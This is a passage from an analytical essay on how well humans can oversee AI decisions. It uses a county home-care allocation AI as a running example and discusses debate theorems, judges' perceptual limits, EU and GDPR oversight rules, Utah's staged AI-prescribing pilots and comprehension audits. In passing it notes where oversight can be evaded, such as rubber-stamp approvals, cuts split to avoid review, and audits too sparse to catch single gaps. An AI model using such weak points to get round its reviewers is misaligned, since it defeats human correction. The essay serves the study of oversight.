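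There are other gaps between the theorem and practice. The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the proof's method for constructing it requires the true answers. Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of claims in each round. Going from five claims to ten multiplies it by about 65,000. The guarantee is about averages, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular case. The first version of the main theorem also had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed.

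The theorems also give people a different role from the one they often have in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that AI users often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer, with no second model arguing against it.

The judge's mistakes cause further problems when debate is used to train a model. In ordinary online learning, if a few of the answers that a model learns from are wrong, its error rate can eventually come close to the share of wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues show that debate can be much more sensitive to wrong judgments. For any number d greater than one, they construct learning problems that a model can learn after making d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but where k misjudged debates cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. This is a worst case, and misjudged debates may do less harm in other learning problems.

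### What a judge cannot tell apart

Some limits have nothing to do with the length of an argument. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a simple lemma about them: if two cases look exactly the same to a judge, her verdict on both must be the same. In symbols, P(s) is what the judge perceives when she looks at case s, and her verdict f(s) depends only on that:

if P(s) = P(s′), then f(s) = f(s′)

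Suppose two residents' files are identical except for their X-rays, one of which shows a small fracture that the caseworker cannot see. If an allocation of ten hours is right for one resident and wrong for the other, she will misjudge one of the two cases, however long she thinks.

Mahran points out that a group of judges can tell two cases apart if any member can. A nurse might divide files into those with and without a medical problem, and an accountant into those with and without a financial one. Together they can recognise four kinds of file. Adding ten nurses who see only what the first one sees would not increase that number. Condorcet had a different reason for adding judges, which is that their random errors tend to cancel out. The group also has to use what its members notice. If eleven caseworkers vote and only one can see a fracture, the other ten can outvote her.

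The lemma sets a strict limit for any particular judge, but the limit can move. A caseworker with software that reads X-rays can distinguish files that she could not distinguish alone. Mahran likewise lets the judge be an AI model alone or the model together with its tools. A final limit would require a difference that no possible combination of people and tools could detect.

The lemma is also a problem for the swamp comparison, because people in a swamp can tell that they are slowing down, while people who miss a distinction altogether may not feel any difficulty. The caseworker's confidence, like her verdict, depends on what she perceives, so she will be equally confident about both X-ray files. Mahran concludes that nobody can find the limit of their own perception unaided.

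### Could a moral reason be beyond human grasp?

The dispute over closure is mostly about science and consciousness, but an AI might also base a decision on a moral reason that no person could understand. Whether the decision could still be good by human values depends on which part of the reason people could not understand.

Suppose the AI gives the last five hours to the man with the daughter because of 10,000 small effects that will together prevent several deaths in the county over thirty years. Nobody can follow all of these effects, but everybody understands why preventing deaths is good, so only the facts are beyond human grasp. Lechner and colleagues begin with a case like this, in which people's true preferences are a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI, for example because it involves long-term planning. Such a decision could be good by human values even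 if no person could see that.

There might also be kinds of harm that nobody can imagine. McGinn observes that words cannot convey what pain is like to someone who has never felt it. But a caseworker who has never had nerve pain can learn that people give up a great deal to avoid it, and can take that into account. She can represent the harm without grasping it intuitively, as physicists do with quantum mechanics. If people would care about an unfamiliar harm once they learned how it resembled harms they know, preventing it is plausibly good by their values.

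The hardest case is a consideration that would move nobody, however much it was explained. Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, so they can allow for moral truths that human minds cannot grasp. McGinn mentions that philosophers have struggled to analyse the concept of the good. This is weak evidence for such truths, because people use many concepts well that they cannot define. Others think that what is good for people to do depends on what they would endorse after ideal reflection. On that view, a consideration that nobody could endorse gives people no moral reason.

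Even a realist would find it hard to call a decision based on such a consideration good by *human* values. The best argument for calling it that is that many people want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and this wish is itself a human value. But nobody could then check whether the AI had found what is right or made a mistake. Testing how well the caseworkers can evaluate such decisions would require a reference judgement, which no person or panel could supply. The county would have to decide whether to accept the AI as a moral authority, and better caseworkers would not help it decide.

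### Closed, or only too long?

Most limits that matter to an organisation are not closure in Vlerick and Boudry's sense. Suppose a full explanation of one allocation takes 10 million hours to read and check. A working life is about 80,000 hours, so one caseworker would need 125 working lives. No individual could finish the explanation, but every part of it could still be within human understanding.

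If the work can be divided, 1,250 people could finish it in four years. At $40 an hour, this would cost $400 million, which no county would spend on five hours of home care a week. This is a budget limit, the kind Shlegeris expects to matter first. Nobody on the team would understand the whole explanation, so each person would have to rely on the others' summaries. If each person summarised one part, and each summary had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, all of them would be right only about 29% of the time. The team's conclusion would be reliable only if it could survive a few mistakes, the same stability requirement that limits prover-estimator debate.

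If the work cannot be divided, one person has to understand the whole explanation. A longer life, faster reading or better notation might still make that possible. Mathematicians have often replaced a long proof with a short one once someone invented the right concept. An explanation is permanently beyond human understanding only if no such improvement would help, and nobody has shown this for any actual AI decision. If a team failed to understand an allocation after four years, we could not tell from that alone whether the team needed more time, a new concept or a different kind of mind.

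## Where should rules draw a line if the limit is gradual?

A caseworker's judgement may fade by degrees, but on Friday afternoon the county either releases the week's hours or holds them back. If a resident sues, a judge has to decide whether the caseworker's approval was a real check. The same problem arises in drink-driving law. The risk of a crash rises steadily with the alcohol in a driver's blood, yet most US states set the legal limit at 0.08% and Utah sets it at 0.05%. Driving doesn't suddenly get worse at either figure. Like the 50% point on an accuracy curve, the limit is a convention, but police can apply it and drivers know what is allowed. A rule about AI needs a similar convention for when human approval still counts as a safeguard.

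### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The article therefore allows oversight to vary by degree, but it sets no error rate or minimum review time.

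These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who gets essential public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If a European county bought its home-care AI today, more than three years could therefore pass before the system had to comply.

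It is also unclear how anyone would show compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* covers options from a simple checklist to an expensive experiment that tests whether oversight works.

That 2025 position paper places the experiment at the resource-intensive end of the range. But a checklist could confirm only that a caseworker had been warned about automation bias, and a warning may not be enough, since philosophers who knew about framing effects were still susceptible to them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act concentrates on providers and does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause over-reliance. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to meet the duty or enforce it.

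The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, draws a sharper line. As adopted in 2016, its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

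European data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". Human involvement has to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

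Australia's aged-care assessors would fail that standard for lack of authority alone, because they cannot replace the tool's result. The county's caseworkers have the authority, but they could hardly consider all the relevant data in 36 seconds per file. They might be able to in ten minutes, and the guidelines leave regulators and courts to decide the cases in between.

### A list of decisions

The simplest line is a list of decisions that always need a person. The AI Act includes such a requirement for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it, although governments can waive this for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

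An inspector can check from the records whether such a rule was followed, without measuring anyone's judgement. But the rule doesn't show how much protection the second person adds. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained people accepted 21% of the hardest false matches. If two such people erred independently, they would both accept about 4%. The real figure would probably be higher, because people tend to make mistakes on the same faces.

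If the county required a person to approve every cut of more than three hours, approval from a trainee who had 36 seconds would count the same as approval from a nurse who had an afternoon. The limit would also stay at three hours after a new tool let caseworkers catch twice as many errors. An official in a hurry could avoid review by splitting a five-hour cut into two smaller ones.

### A measured error rate

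The county could instead count approval as a safeguard only while caseworkers catch at least 80% of planted errors and reject no more than 10% of good allocations. This test tracks the evaluability frontier as long as the planted errors are as subtle as the AI's real mistakes. If caseworkers lose practice or the AI's mistakes become subtler, caseworkers will catch fewer planted errors, and the county will have to act once they catch less than 80%.

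The test needs many planted errors. A team that really catches 75% of errors would pass a test with 50 planted errors about 26% of the time, but would pass one with 200 about 6% of the time. Scores also vary from month to month, so a county that stopped all allocations at 79% and restarted them at 81% would cause a lot of disruption for little gain in safety. It could set a warning level above the stopping level and investigate when scores fell between the two.

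Planting an error requires a judgement already accepted as correct, though, so planted errors can't test how well people review contested choices, such as the one between the widow and the man whose daughter cares for him. A score of 90% on such a test therefore wouldn't justify automating those choices.

### Review that loosens with experience

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that reduces physician review in stages. An AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so the scheme combines staged review with a fixed category of treatments.

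The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and does not endorse the technology. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output. It may share de-identified patient data with outside auditors the state has vetted.

If a physician found no errors in 100 patients, that would show only that the AI's error rate is probably below 3%. Finding none in 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error, so a staged scheme can overrate the AI if physicians are inattentive.

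This matters more when the stages depend on agreement between the AI and its reviewers. DevStyler describes another Utah pilot, for prescription renewals, in which the AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and at least 99% of the next 1,000 before monthly sampling begins. The first stage allows at most four disagreements. The table shows the AI's chance of passing that stage if physicians approve every good renewal but differ in how many bad ones they notice.

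| Renewals that are bad | Chance of passing if physicians notice all of them | Chance of passing if physicians notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 99% |
| 3% | 13% | 68% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 25% |

If the physician approved every renewal, the AI would be certain to pass. Planting a few bad renewals among the 250 would reveal this, so staged schemes work better when combined with a measured error rate. The scheme should also return to an earlier stage when a new version of the AI is introduced, since the old version's record may not apply to it.

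AI safety researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 also favoured proceeding in stages. Their research priorities include real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, rolled out cautiously and gradually like clinical trials. Clinical trials normally have rules for stopping early as well as for continuing, and a scheme for handing decisions to AI would need both.

### Testing whether researchers understand their own work

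*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, proposes testing the people who approve AI's work at AI companies whose models write most of their code. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. They would have to explain how the work was designed, what it does and why they made the main choices, without help from AI. At least one person would have to be able to answer on each important aspect. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

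A single critical gap in their understanding is enough for a failure. Work on that piece of research then stops, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including internal releases, until the people responsible have fixed the gap. After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

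The audits sample a small part of the research. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The method is therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than a single dangerous gap.

The proposal's evidence that attention is declining comes from public software projects. People still formally reviewed about 80% of code changes that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate on those changes and to 36% on changes that showed signs of AI use. Reviewers may have commented less because the code was better, so this evidence is only suggestive.

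No company has tried the audits, and the grading standards are untested. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it, and competing companies have a reason to weaken the standard. A pass would show that the researchers understood the work, but not that they had judged it well.

### How far before the limit?

Rules can also set the limit well before the point where tests show reviewers failing. *Comprehension Audits* cites a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A favourable test result doesn't exempt a company from such a rule. Setting the limit early also protects against reviewers failing abruptly and without warning.

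How early the line should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the county scores files for difficulty from 0 to 10. It lets the AI propose allocations up to some score, subject to a caseworker's approval, and has its staff work out harder ones by hand. Each point by which the line falls short of the caseworkers' true limit wastes $10,000 in staff time, and each point beyond it does $90,000 of harm. The total cost is lowest when:

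chance that the line is too high = cost of stopping short / (cost of stopping short + cost of going too far)

Here the acceptable chance of setting the line above the true limit is 10%. If the county thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 8, it should set the line at 2.6, far below the middle of the range. If testing narrows the range to between 4 and 6, the county can raise the line to 4.2. Better measurement lets it hand over more decisions without a greater chance of going too far. If the harm came all at once, as it might with a true threshold, even a slight overshoot could do enough harm to justify a line lower than the formula gives.

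People in Utah have been arguing about these drawbacks. The state's earlier pilot lets an AI from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state's Medical Licensing Board urged officials to suspend the pilot in April 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that complex or conflicting cases must go to a physician.

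Hooper Lundy reports that the known incidents ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". That is reassuring, but it covers only the errors that somebody noticed. Suspending the pilot could also harm patients, because a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug she needs. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate behavioural healthcare. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that supervised trials also show which existing steps protect patients and which only cause delay. A ban would produce no such evidence, so a limit that was too cautious at first might stay that way.

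A precise rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written for. *Comprehension Audits* quotes an AI researcher who observed that red lines have less to do with the danger that prompted them as they become more concrete. A rule against cuts of more than three hours is easy to enforce, but a two-hour cut may do more harm to a man who cannot get out of bed than a larger cut would do to someone else.

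### Who should choose between the widow and the man with the daughter?

If Irving is right to expect a sudden "phase shift", the county should keep value-laden choices well away from the suspected threshold. It should be especially strict about choices it can't reverse, because the harm might be done before its tests showed a failure. If Shlegeris is right that cost is the main limit, the county can hand over one kind of choice at a time, pay for enough review of each, and take a choice back when caseworkers' scores fall. If no human could understand some reasons, nobody could tell a decision based on them from a mistake. The county could then restrict the AI to reasons that a caseworker can follow, and accept that some allocations would be worse.

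On any of these views, no test can confirm that the choice between the widow and the man with the daughter is correct. The county council could instead decide in public how much weight to give a broken hip relative to a lost income, let the AI apply that weight, and have caseworkers check the facts. A resident who thought the weighting left out something important about her life could appeal to a person with the authority to change the result.

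People on the council would still choose the weight, even if the AI made every allocation. Some people would also want a person to make each allocation, even if an AI would choose better, because they think the county owes residents a decision from someone who has to answer for it. That argument doesn't depend on how well caseworkers can evaluate the AI, so measuring their judgement couldn't settle it.
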